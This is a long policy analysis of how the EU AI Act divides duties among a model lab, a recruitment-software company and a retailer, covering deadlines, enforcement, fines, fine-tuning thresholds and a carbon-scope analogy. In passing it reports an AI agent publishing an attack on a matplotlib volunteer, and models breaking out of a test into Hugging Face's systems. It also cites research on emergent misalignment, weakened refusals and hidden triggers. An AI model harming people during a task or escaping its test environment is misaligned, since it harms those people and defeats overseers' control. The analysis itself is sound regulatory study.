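A retailer that buys a compliant tool still has duties under Article 26, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. It must follow the tool's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A junior employee who isn't allowed to overrule the ranking would not be enough. If the retailer controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep any of the tool's logs that it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. Before using such a system on its own staff, for instance to decide promotions, it must inform them and their representatives.

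The retailer also has to monitor how the tool performs. If the retailer has reason to think that using the tool as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using it and tell the supplier and the national authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must tell the supplier first and then the authority.

The retailer's duties under Article 26 depend on it noticing a problem. If it receives 200 applications for a job, perhaps ten of them from people with long employment gaps, it may see nothing odd when none of those ten gets an interview. The software company could find the pattern across hundreds of customers, but only if its monitoring under Article 72 collects enough detail from them.

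According to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, Article 86 gives the rejected applicant a right to an explanation if the decision has a significant adverse effect. The retailer has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The applicant makes the request to the retailer, although the software company and the lab know far more about why the model ranked the applicant as it did.

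Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment covers how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it may affect and harm, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs. The deployer must send the results to the authority. A town council that buys the ranking tool would have to do the assessment, but an ordinary retailer would not, even though applicants face the same risk in both cases.

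The transparency duties in Article 50 apply whether or not a system is high-risk. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the provider has to build certain notices into the product and the deployer has to inform the public. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to AI, and must put machine-readable marks on content their systems generate. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. A shop that uses cameras to read customers' emotions and choose advertisements for them must put up a sign.

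If the ranking tool interviewed applicants by chat, the software company would have to let them know that they were talking to an AI. But if the tool only sorts applications, Article 50 does not require either company to tell applicants anything. The duty to inform them in that case comes from Article 26, which does not yet apply. Until it does, data protection law may give applicants other rights to information.

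### What is in force now

The model providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The transparency duties took effect the same day. Companies whose content generators were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks.

The high-risk duties were also due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products or is itself such a product.

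| Company | Duties in force in December 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Documentation, information for system providers, copyright policy, training summary; for models with systemic risk, also evaluation, mitigation, incident reports and security | The same |
| Recruitment-software company | Transparency, where the tool chats or generates content; support for staff's understanding of AI | Also the high-risk requirements, conformity assessment and monitoring after sale |
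| Retailer | Transparency for certain uses; support for staff's understanding of AI | Also instructions, oversight, input data, monitoring, logs, suspension and notices |

The Act's bans on certain practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces, already apply to everyone. Older commentary that gives August 2026 as the start of the high-risk rules is now wrong, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

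The Act's high-risk rules will not cover every tool from December 2027. Under Article 111, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they do not apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on sale by then. If the recruitment-software company launches its tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new customers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exemption covers "operators", which includes deployers, so the retailer would not have the Article 26 duties for that tool either. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

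How long the exemption lasts in practice may depend on the lab. If the lab retires the underlying model, the software company may move the tool to a newer one, and the Omnibus does not say whether that is a significant design change. It should count as one, because two models can behave very differently after the same fine-tuning, as Betley and colleagues found. Few tools built on general-purpose models will stay exempt for long if authorities take that view, but if they don't, the companies with the oldest designs will have the fewest duties.

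### Who enforces the duties

Only the AI Office oversees the lab's duties as a model provider. National market surveillance authorities supervise the software company and the retailer. If those two companies are in different countries, one set of bad shortlists could involve three authorities. A national authority that cannot get the information it needs about the model can ask the AI Office to obtain it.

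Supervision is simpler if the model and the system come from the same company or corporate group. If the lab sold its own ranking tool, the AI Office alone would supervise both the model and the tool under Article 75 as amended. It could inspect the lab's premises in the EU, copy its records and order it to give access to the tool. If the lab refused, the AI Office could charge it up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for every day of delay. The retailer would still answer to its national authority, unless it belonged to the same group as the lab.

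This exclusive power has exceptions. National authorities keep control of AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and of certain systems provided by police forces, border agencies and financial institutions. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. A national authority that suspects a breach in one of the AI Office's cases can ask it to investigate, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will.

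A single supervisor has the advantage of access to both the original model and the finished tool, so it can compare them. But most businesses that adapt models are independent of the labs, so supervision will remain divided in most cases.

Since 2 August, the AI Office has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Its author, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative and takes the requests to mean that the Office now expects labs to have their documents ready. The Office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers,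 and for companies that build on a model and believe its provider has not met its duties. In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Staffing is a weakness at both levels. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Member states were further behind. Only eight had told the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高. The deadline was August 2025.

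### How large the fines can be

For most breaches by system providers and deployers, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Model providers can be fined up to the same sum or percentage, but only if the Commission finds that they acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum is €35 million or 7 per cent for using a banned practice, and €7.5 million or 1 per cent for giving authorities misleading information.

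Invented sales figures illustrate the effect in the recruitment example. A software company with sales of €20 million could pay at most €600,000 for failing to test its tool. A retailer with sales of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million for failing to supervise the same tool. A lab with sales of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million for a breach of its own duties. The ceilings depend on the companies' size rather than their share in causing the failure, so the company with the most specific duties could well face the smallest maximum fine.

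These amounts are maximums. When an authority sets a fine under Article 99, it must consider the harm, the company's cooperation, whether the company acted intentionally or carelessly, and its "degree of responsibility" in view of the precautions it took. The authority therefore has some room to fine a careful retailer less than a careless supplier. However, each fine is for a company's own breach, and the Act has no formula for dividing responsibility for one failure among several companies.

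The list of duties that carry the 3 per cent ceiling does not include Article 27, which requires the rights assessment. A council that skips the assessment could still face a penalty under national law, but each country decides whether and how much to fine public bodies. The applicant can complain to the authority about any breach but receives none of the money from a fine.

### Failures that no duty covers

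The recruitment example shows the clearest gap today. If the tool rejects parents in December 2026, the software company has not broken any AI Act duty to test for bias, because that duty has not begun. The retailer has no duty under the Act to check the rankings. The right to an explanation probably doesn't help yet either, because it applies only if the tool is a high-risk system, and the rules that define those systems are also postponed. Equality and data protection law still apply, but neither requires a conformity assessment or the monitoring in Article 72.

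A second gap will remain after 2027. The high-risk list covers particular uses of AI, and the European Commission says that most AI systems pose little or no risk. Suppose the same retailer runs a customer-service chatbot on the same lab's model, and the chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas. Article 50 requires the chatbot's provider to make clear that it is AI, but the Act does not require the provider to test for dangerous advice, keep logs or report the incident. The lab may have duties if its model poses systemic risk, but a single bad answer from a retailer's chatbot is not a systemic risk. Consumer and product safety law may help the customer.

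Software agents raise the same difficulty. The agent that published an attack on a matplotlib volunteer was doing programming work, which is not on the high-risk list. So whoever gave it the means to publish would not have had a deployer's duty to supervise it under Article 26, even if the postponed rules had been in force. Unless someone used the agent for a banned purpose, the Act would have dealt with its behaviour mainly through the lab's duties, and only if the model was powerful enough for those duties to apply.

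That last condition leaves out many models. The smallest models in which Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment are far below the threshold for systemic risk. Providers of such models must keep the records required by Article 53 but don't have to test how the models behave. If the model is open-source, its provider needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

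Within the high-risk rules, Article 9 covers only risks that the system's design, or adequate technical information, can reasonably reduce. The software company still can't blame everything on the lab, because it can choose a different model, add its own checks or warn the retailer. But it may not have been able to reasonably foresee a flaw that appears only in rare conditions and that the lab never mentioned. If the model falls below the systemic-risk threshold, the lab had no duty to look for the flaw either. The applicant could therefore have lost the interview even though each company did what the Act required.

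The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. It is debatable whether that exception covers a test that reaches real systems by mistake. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

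### The argument over the delay

The Omnibus justifies the delay on the grounds that the technical standards, the national authorities and the bodies that assess products were not ready on time, which made compliance more expensive than lawmakers had expected. Article 9, for example, requires the software company to reach an acceptable level of risk but doesn't specify how to measure it. Without a standard, a small firm would have had to pay to develop its own method, and then perhaps pay again if the eventual standard required a different one. In some countries, it might not have known which authority to ask for help.

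Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus delayed the requirements without fixing this, calling its changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, companies will face the same excessive requirements in 2027. Civil society groups, by contrast, have urged EU leaders to support full enforcement, as Uuk reports.

The official case for the delay is convincing for conformity assessment, which is hard to do well without agreed methods, but weaker for the retailer's duties. The retailer does not need a European technical standard to assign a trained person to check the rankings, keep logs for six months or tell applicants about the tool. Some of its duties do rely on the supplier's instructions, so lawmakers could not have completely separated the retailer's duties from the supplier's, but they could have started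 the simpler ones on time. Applicants will wait sixteen months longer for these protections, partly because governments missed their own deadlines, and the wait may be longer still for tools already on the market by then.

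## When does a fine-tuner take over the provider's duties?

A company that changes someone else's model or product can take on a provider's duties under the AI Act, which has separate tests for models and high-risk systems. The recruitment-software company is already the provider of its ranking tool, but it needs to know whether fine-tuning the lab's model also makes it a model provider. The retailer is only a deployer, but it could become the tool's provider by altering the tool or putting it to a new use.

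### A third of the original compute

Under the Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify how much fine-tuning that takes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, as an indicator of such a change. A modifier counts as a provider if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

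Fine-tuners often don't know how much compute the lab used. If they can't find out or estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵, and the Commission uses 10²³ as a rough minimum for a general-purpose model. The fallback thresholds are generally stricter than the main rule, because a third of a model's actual compute is higher if the model was trained with more than the minimum. A company planning a very large modification therefore has good reason to ask the lab how much compute it used.

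A fine-tuner that becomes a provider has duties only for its modification. It must document its changes and the data it added, and its copyright policy and public training summary need to cover only those data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the fine-tuner must then notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 safety duties.

The threshold applies only to modifiers other than the original lab. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, further training by the original lab never creates a new model, however much compute it takes. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the lab's own service, it can be unclear which of them is the modifier. The lab may keep control of the weights, and the European Commission suggests that this control may be important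 in deciding.

### The sum for a small fine-tune

For many language models, the Commission's annex gives a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer trained an open model with 32 billion parameters (the model's weights) on 18 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), the figure for one of the small models in the annex. A fine-tuner then trains it in one pass over 6,000 examples of about 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens in all.

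- Original training: 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations
- Fine-tuning: 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁶) ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third threshold | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Fallback threshold if the original compute is unknown | about 170 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Fine-tune on 6,000 examples | 3 million | 5.8 × 10¹⁷ |

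The fine-tune uses about one two-millionth of the compute needed to reach the threshold. If the developer had used 36 trillion tokens, as in another of the Commission's examples, the fraction would be one four-millionth. Even against the fallback figure, the fine-tune's compute is nearly 60,000 times too small.

The number of parameters is the same on both sides and cancels out, so the rule depends on whether the fine-tuner used more than a third as many tokens as the lab. Reaching that threshold here would take 12 billion examples.

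Yet Betley and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with just 6,000 examples. In principle, the European Commission could still treat such a fine-tuner as a provider, because compute is only an indicator and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. This looks unlikely in practice because, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. The underlying test also fits this case poorly, because a model that starts giving malicious advice hasn't become more general or more capable. Its systemic risk might have changed, but the model in this example is below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

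Even if the rule applied to this fine-tuner, it would have little effect on safety, because the company would have to do some paperwork on its 6,000 examples but not test how the model behaves. Those who want a lower threshold for ordinary models need to explain what the extra providers would then have to do.

The threshold matters more for models trained with the most compute. Suppose a lab trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and another company adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total passes 10²⁵, but the addition is only 22 per cent of the original. According to Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning*, the Commission's consultation draft would have made the second company a provider. Hacker and Holweg approved of this rule because it would have stopped companies from avoiding systemic-risk duties by splitting the training between them. The final guidelines have no such rule in their section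 on modifiers.

### Why the Commission chose compute

The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy and that few modifications currently meet the threshold. It says the rule is mainly meant for a time when companies spend much more on modifying models. That may happen soon. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that later training accounted for perhaps 40 per cent of all the compute behind OpenAI's o1. If a separate company had done that training, it would have used two-thirds as much compute as the lab used for the rest, and would have become a provider.

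The argument for the rule is that anyone can apply it. A firm with five employees can multiply three numbers before it starts training and find out whether it would take on the provider's duties, without hiring a lawyer or an evaluator. Under a test based on behaviour, the firm would find out only after it had paid for the training. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent of the true figure, which is accurate enough when most fine-tunes are thousands or millions of times below the threshold. The rule also treats large and small models alike, because modifying a larger model with the same amount of data takes proportionally more compute.

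This is a good defence where the duties are mostly paperwork, because a regulator would learn very little from thousands of small firms' summaries of their customer emails.

It is less convincing for models with systemic risk. The Commission gives a heavy modifier the Article 55 duties on the grounds that the lab cannot reasonably foresee how so large a modification will change the risk. This implies that the lab can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should cover them in its own assessment. That is fair for weakened refusals, a well-known result of fine-tuning. But a lab could hardly foresee the hidden behaviour that Clarke and colleagues produced by mixing two particular datasets. In such cases, the lab can't see the data, and these rules don't require the fine-tuner to look for problems.

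### Three ways to become the provider of a high-risk system

Compute plays no part in the test for systems. Under Article 25(1), which applies with the other high-risk rules from December 2027, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk;
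- changes the purpose of another system, such as a general chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original supplier then stops being the provider of that particular system, though it usually has to cooperate with the company that takes over.

A company can also become a provider by rebranding a system, without making any technical change. If the retailer puts its own logo on the ranking tool, it becomes the provider of a product it may not understand. Hacker and Holweg defend this, arguing that a company that puts its reputation behind a product should answer for it. They would extend the rule to general-purpose models, so that a firm offering its staff a rebranded "PromptCompany-GPT" would become a model provider but could avoid this by calling it "UnicornGPT". That goes further than the Act's definition, under which a model provider must have developed the model or had someone develop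 it. It would also be odd for safety duties to depend on the name a firm chose.

A change made after a system is on the market is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment, although under EU product guidance companies can reuse tests of parts the change did not affect.

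Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying this definition. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) reports that they were still forthcoming in June 2026. The paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that supported or contributed to the paper's series, which is relevant to its warnings about the burden on business. Its examples are still useful because they concern a retailer with a hiring tool.

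### The retailer changes its hiring tool

In Schnurr's main example, the vendor has assessed the tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses it to judge existing staff for promotion. It gives the tool performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of the candidates. Schnurr thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification, and it is hard to see how it could be anything else. Promotion is a separate use on the high-risk list, and nobody validated the original model on those data. The retailer would become the provider and have to assess a system whose core it did not build. (If the video feature tried to infer emotions, it would also run into the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work.)

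Schnurr describes several smaller changes without deciding whether they are substantial. Much depends on what the vendor included in its first assessment.

HR periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the model's relative accuracy across demographic groups may change. If the vendor never planned for retraining and the change affects compliance, the retraining is probably a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance. However, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, know of no technique for predicting how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour. The vendor therefore cannot truthfully promise a particular result, but it can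 plan a procedure, such as rerunning the same fairness test after each retraining and keeping the old model if the new one fails. For example, if the first assessment allows a two-year employment gap to lower an applicant's ranking by at most five places, and the retrained model lowers it by nine, the new version is outside the plan.

**A changed cut-off score.** HR uses the vendor's settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the score needed for the shortlist. The vendor must have expected customers to use the page, so a change within the range it assessed should not count as substantial. The risk can still change. Suppose 100 applicants have employment gaps and 100 do not. At a cut-off of 70 points, 10 applicants with gaps and 20 without make the shortlist. At 60 points, 15 and 40 do. More applicants with gaps get through, but their chance of being shortlisted falls from a half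 to three-eighths of the other applicants' chance, so a vendor that lets customers choose any cut-off ought to test more than one.

Suppose the vendor of a ranking tool replaces the general-purpose model underneath it with a newer one, and accuracy changes significantly. The vendor remains the provider and should do a new assessment, unless the first one covered this replacement. The Act's recitals give a change of operating system as an example of something that may affect compliance, and a new model is a much bigger change for a ranking tool. An assessment that covered "future models" in general would be of little use, because the vendor could not have tested them.

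The retailer leaves the tool unchanged but uses it for every vacancy, including senior ones. This is still recruitment, and Schnurr finds it harder to judge an expansion within one listed use than a move from one listed use to another. But the vendor assessed the tool against a profile for entry-level shop work, so using it to choose a finance director looks like a new purpose in the ordinary sense of the word.

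As Schnurr points out, the vendor has a strategic choice about how broad to make its first assessment. A broad one requires more testing but lets customers change more without becoming providers. A narrow one costs the vendor less but leaves more of the risk of reassessment with customers, who may not realise it. A retailer buying such a tool should ask which changes the assessment covers before its HR department adjusts anything.

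A company could also make many small changes, none substantial by itself, and end up with a very different product. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could consider a periodic check on their combined effect, although this would add to companies' costs. He recommends that the Commission's guidelines list changes that do and do not count as substantial, like the worked examples that already exist for medical software. Such lists would help HR departments more than another general definition.

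The definition works least well when several systems depend on one another. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to raise the alarm if a patient deteriorates afterwards. The alarm system sets its thresholds using the first system's scores. The first system's vendor then recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, making it more accurate for elderly patients. That is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarm system now receives scores unlike those its maker tested it with, and it may miss deteriorating patients even though nobody has changed it.

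### When HR uses an ordinary chatbot

A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on a general chatbot clearly gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose and becomes a provider. The case is less clear when staff simply use the chatbot at work. Hacker and Holweg argue that if an HR department runs even a few candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening, the company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if people check every result. Schnurr is less sure about cases where HR staff rank candidates themselves but use a chatbot to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. He warns that a low threshold would turn a great many deployers into providers.

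The best place to draw the line may be between screening candidates and summarizing their CVs. Screening decides who stays in the running, whereas a summary leaves that decision to the reader, at least if the reader also looks at the CV. But a summary that omits the reason for an employment gap can do as much damage as a low score. The strict view would also in effect forbid this use of ChatGPT, because an ordinary employer could not realistically carry out a conformity assessment of it. That may be a sensible policy for hiring, but lawmakers should have adopted it openly.

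### Adding a judgement about consequences

Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the compute threshold for modified models and adding "consequence scanning", a structured look at what might go wrong. It draws on failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe, frequent and easy to detect they are. If the scan finds major new risks, the modifier would become a provider even if it used very little compute.

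They prefer this to two simpler approaches. One would treat every fine-tune as substantial unless thorough tests showed otherwise, which they think would overburden small firms. The other is the Commission's one-third rule, which they consider too easy to satisfy. In one of their examples, a company fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech from an internet forum and releases a chatbot. The lab had no part in this and a chatbot isn't on the high-risk list, so nobody has to evaluate the result unless the fine-tuner counts as a provider, which it almost certainly does not under the one-third rule.

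The combined test would work well here, since anyone who reads the training data can guess its effects. It can also handle changes that use no training compute. For example, connecting a model to a company's ordinary archive would not normally make the company a model provider, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files might. If a maintenance assistant draws on outdated manuals and a worker is hurt, Hacker and Holweg would leave the matter to tort law and the rules for systems rather than those for models, because evaluating the model would not reveal that the manuals were wrong.

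The evidence on fine-tuning gives the test less support. Qi and colleagues weakened models' refusals by fine-tuning on harmless data, and a scan of that data would have found nothing alarming. A reviewer who saw Betley and colleagues' flawed code would probably have predicted that a model trained on it would write flawed code, but before 2025 few would have predicted broader misbehaviour. Consequence scanning depends on foresight, which is poorest for these failures. Hacker and Holweg cite emergent misalignment as a reason to scan every fine-tune, but it is a better reason to test the finished model.

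Firms would also have an incentive to scan carelessly, since a careful scan might find a major risk and bring new duties. Regulators would therefore have to check the quality of the scans, which would use up much of the time that the compute rule saves. And unless the risk is systemic, a firm that becomes a provider would still have only the documentation duties.

### Measuring how far behaviour has moved

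A more direct method is to test the model before and after the modification and treat it as new if its behaviour has changed enough. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi and colleagues worked out how this might be done, though the study does not represent the Commission's position.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer a method that scores the original and modified models on several broad capabilities and adds up the absolute differences. If the original scores 6, 5, 7 and 4 in four areas and the modified version scores 6, 5, 8 and 3, the distance is 2. This would detect a model that had become much better or worse at a range of tasks, but it could easily miss emergent misalignment, because a model that has become malicious may be as capable as before. They recognise that a model's tendencies, and so its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same, and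 they leave measuring tendencies to future work.

Their other method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions. The measure, called CAPA, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both versions answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. Two unrelated models that were equally accurate would agree on about 65 per cent of questions, because both would be right on 64 per cent and make the same mistake on a little over 1 per cent. If the two versions agree on 90 per cent, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.71. A score of 1 means the models always make the same choice, and 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would. The score depends heavily on the questions. For example, a hidden trigger phrase would go undetected unless one of the questions happened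 to contain it.

Pacchiardi and colleagues do not propose a threshold for either measure, because they regard that as a policy decision. They suggest testing whether easier-to-measure indicators, including compute and the amount of data, can predict changes in behaviour for the most common kinds of modification. If compute predicted these changes well, the Commission's rule would have much better support. But they also observe that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects. A threshold high enough to indicate major new abilities may be far too high to detect the loss of a safeguard.

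### Duties without provider status

Williams and colleagues consider what policymakers could require of modifiers and labs without first settling who counts as a provider. One option is to make labs responsible for reducing the risks of modification, for instance by building stronger safeguards or limiting what customers can change. This suits a regulator that wants to deal with a few well-resourced companies, and labs can best make a model's refusals harder to remove by fine-tuning. But labs may respond by forbidding useful modifications, and if their safeguards fail, the regulator may have no power to act against the company that removed them.

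Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for everyone and some requirements on labs. They want policymakers to monitor companies that modify models and prepare targeted duties for those that can still raise risks to an unacceptable level. They prefer this to regulating all modifiers at once, because the group ranges from individuals to large corporations and is growing quickly. They think the lightest approach, relying only on voluntary guidance and tort law, may not be enough.

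Their option of requiring modifiers to test what they have made could fill much of the gap that the compute rule leaves. The duty could apply whether or not the modifier counts as a provider. Before release, a fine-tuner could ask the original model and its own version the same few dozen open-ended questions, many times each, and compare the answers. Eight such questions were enough to expose the problem in Betley and colleagues' experiment. The comparison would miss behaviour that depends on a hidden trigger, and a small firm would need someone else to write the questions and keep them up to date. But the test would cost far less than an Article 55 evaluation and reveal more about the model than a summary of its training data.

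## Can safety responsibilities be sorted into scopes as emissions are?

Under the AI Act, one company counts as the provider and has most of the duties. In carbon accounting, by contrast, every company accounts for emissions across its whole value chain and sorts them by how close they are to its own operations. Regulators could try the same approach with AI failures, requiring the lab, the recruitment-software company and the retailer each to report on a bad ranking.

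No established scheme sorts AI safety responsibilities into scopes as emissions are sorted. The nearest is the *AI Security Scoping Matrix* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which sorts a customer's use of AI into five scopes, from the least ownership of the model and its data to the most. According to the AWS security blog, the customer in Scopes 1 and 2 controls its own data and the supplier controls almost everything else. This reverses the numbering for carbon emissions, where Scope 1 is what a company controls most. The matrix also helps customers choose security measures rather than dividing responsibility for failures. *The AI ESG protocol* (2022) is closer in purpose to emissions reporting, since it proposes a tool for disclosing the environmental, social and governance impacts of a company's AI. The following mapping is only an illustration.

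### One rejected applicant in three accounts

Scope 1 could cover the behaviour of anything a company trains, changes or operates. Scope 2 would cover behaviour it inherits from a model it buys, much as a factory's Scope 2 emissions come from electricity that someone else generated. Scope 3 would cover failures anywhere else in the chain.

Suppose investigators compare versions of the ranking tool. They find that the lab's original model ranks an applicant with a two-year employment gap 2 places lower than an identical applicant without one, and that fine-tuning on recruiters' past decisions lowers the applicant with the gap another 7 places. The retailer has also set the tool to reject everyone below 20th place without anyone reading their applications. A mother with such a gap who would otherwise have come 12th comes 21st and is rejected.

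| Part of the failure | Lab's account | Recruitment-software company's account | Retailer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model costs her 2 places | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 |
| Fine-tuning costs her 7 more | Scope 3 | Scope 1 | Scope 2 |
| Tool rejects everyone below 20th place | Scope 3 | Scope 3 | Scope 1 |

The lab's 2 places are in the retailer's Scope 3 because the retailer bought nothing from the lab. This follows the rule for electricity. Michael Gillenwater, a carbon-accounting specialist at the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, points out in *Myth Busting* (2024) that Scope 2 includes only the power station's own emissions. Emissions from mining its coal belong in the customer's Scope 3.

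The table is useful in that it places each part of the failure in exactly one company's Scope 1, and that company can usually fix it most directly. The software company can remove the biased verdicts and retrain, and the retailer can switch off automatic rejection the same day. But this depends on treating the retailer as the operator of only its settings. The retailer could equally be said to operate the whole tool, which would put all three rows in its Scope 1.

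### Who operates a model?

Carbon accountants have the same trouble with shared assets. The GHG Protocol lets a company count emissions in proportion to its ownership (*equity share*). Alternatively, the company can count all emissions from operations it has the authority to run (*operational control*) or from those whose financial policies it directs for its own benefit (*financial control*).

Suppose a data centre emits 100 tonnes. Firm A owns 40 per cent and runs it, while firm B owns 60 per cent and controls the finances. Under equity share, A reports 40 tonnes and B reports 60. If both use financial control, B reports all 100, and if both use operational control, A reports all 100. But if A chooses operational control and B chooses financial control, each reports 100 tonnes in Scope 1. If they reverse those choices, neither reports anything. Gillenwater therefore qualifies the rule that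 only one company reports each Scope 1 emission, because it does not fully hold when companies choose different boundaries.

Equity share works poorly for AI. A cloud company that owned a quarter of the lab would have to record a quarter of each failure, but a failure such as a rejected application is hard to divide. Financial control works better. It would assign failures to the company that directs the product and earns the revenue from it. For the ranking tool, that is the software company, whoever owns the servers. The AI Act's definition of a provider gives a similar answer.

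Operational control depends on where the model runs. *Accounting for Scope 3 Use-Phase Emissions for Software Companies* (Levy and Azim, 2026) describes how the German company SAP accounts for emissions from the electricity its software uses. When customers run the software on their own servers, SAP counts the emissions in Scope 3, as use of a sold product. When SAP runs its cloud software in its own data centres, it counts them in Scopes 1 and 2. When it rents computing from a large cloud company, it usually counts the emissions in Scope 3, as a purchase.

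Applied to failures, SAP's method would put a hosted model's behaviour in the lab's Scope 1 and an open-weight model's behaviour in its Scope 3, even if the weights were identical and had the same bias against parents. A lab could therefore shrink its Scope 1 by publishing the weights, just as a brand can shrink its own by closing its factories. To prevent this, Scope 1 would have to include what a company trains as well as what it operates. But then the same bias would fall in Scope 1 for both the lab and a customer running a downloaded copy.

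That overlap may be acceptable. A customer that downloads the weights resembles a factory that burns gas in its own boiler, which counts as Scope 1 even though another firm supplied the gas. A customer that sends requests to the lab's servers is more like a buyer of electricity. The customer that downloaded the weights can retrain, filter or shut down its copy, and the lab no longer can, so it makes sense for that customer to account for more.

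When a company fine-tunes a model through a lab's interface, the company chooses the data, while the lab keeps the weights, decides which data to accept and can withdraw the fine-tuned model. The equivalent in emissions accounting is a leased asset. DNB, a Norwegian bank, counts fuel burned in its leased company cars under Scope 1 because its staff drive them, even though another firm owns them. By that reasoning, the fine-tuner should account for whatever its data changed in the model, even though it never holds the weights. The lab should still account for the original model's behaviour and any failure in its own screening of the data.

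Assigning responsibility by hosting also gives the host too much. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) uses operational control and includes the electricity for customers' fine-tuning and end users' queries within the AI developer's boundary, leaving out only minor items such as the users' laptops. This is reasonable for electricity, because the developer's machines consume it whoever sends the query. But whether an answer does harm can depend almost entirely on the customer's instructions and how the customer uses the answer. Assigning failures to whoever runs the servers would make the lab responsible for the retailer's cut-off.

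Levy and Azim report that software companies still disagree about which Scope 3 category their cloud emissions belong in, and that many people in the industry think the choice makes little difference to what they could do about those emissions. In disclosure, this kind of disagreement mainly makes companies hard to compare. If legal duties depended on the category, companies would have good reason to dispute it.

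### Why failures don't add up like tonnes

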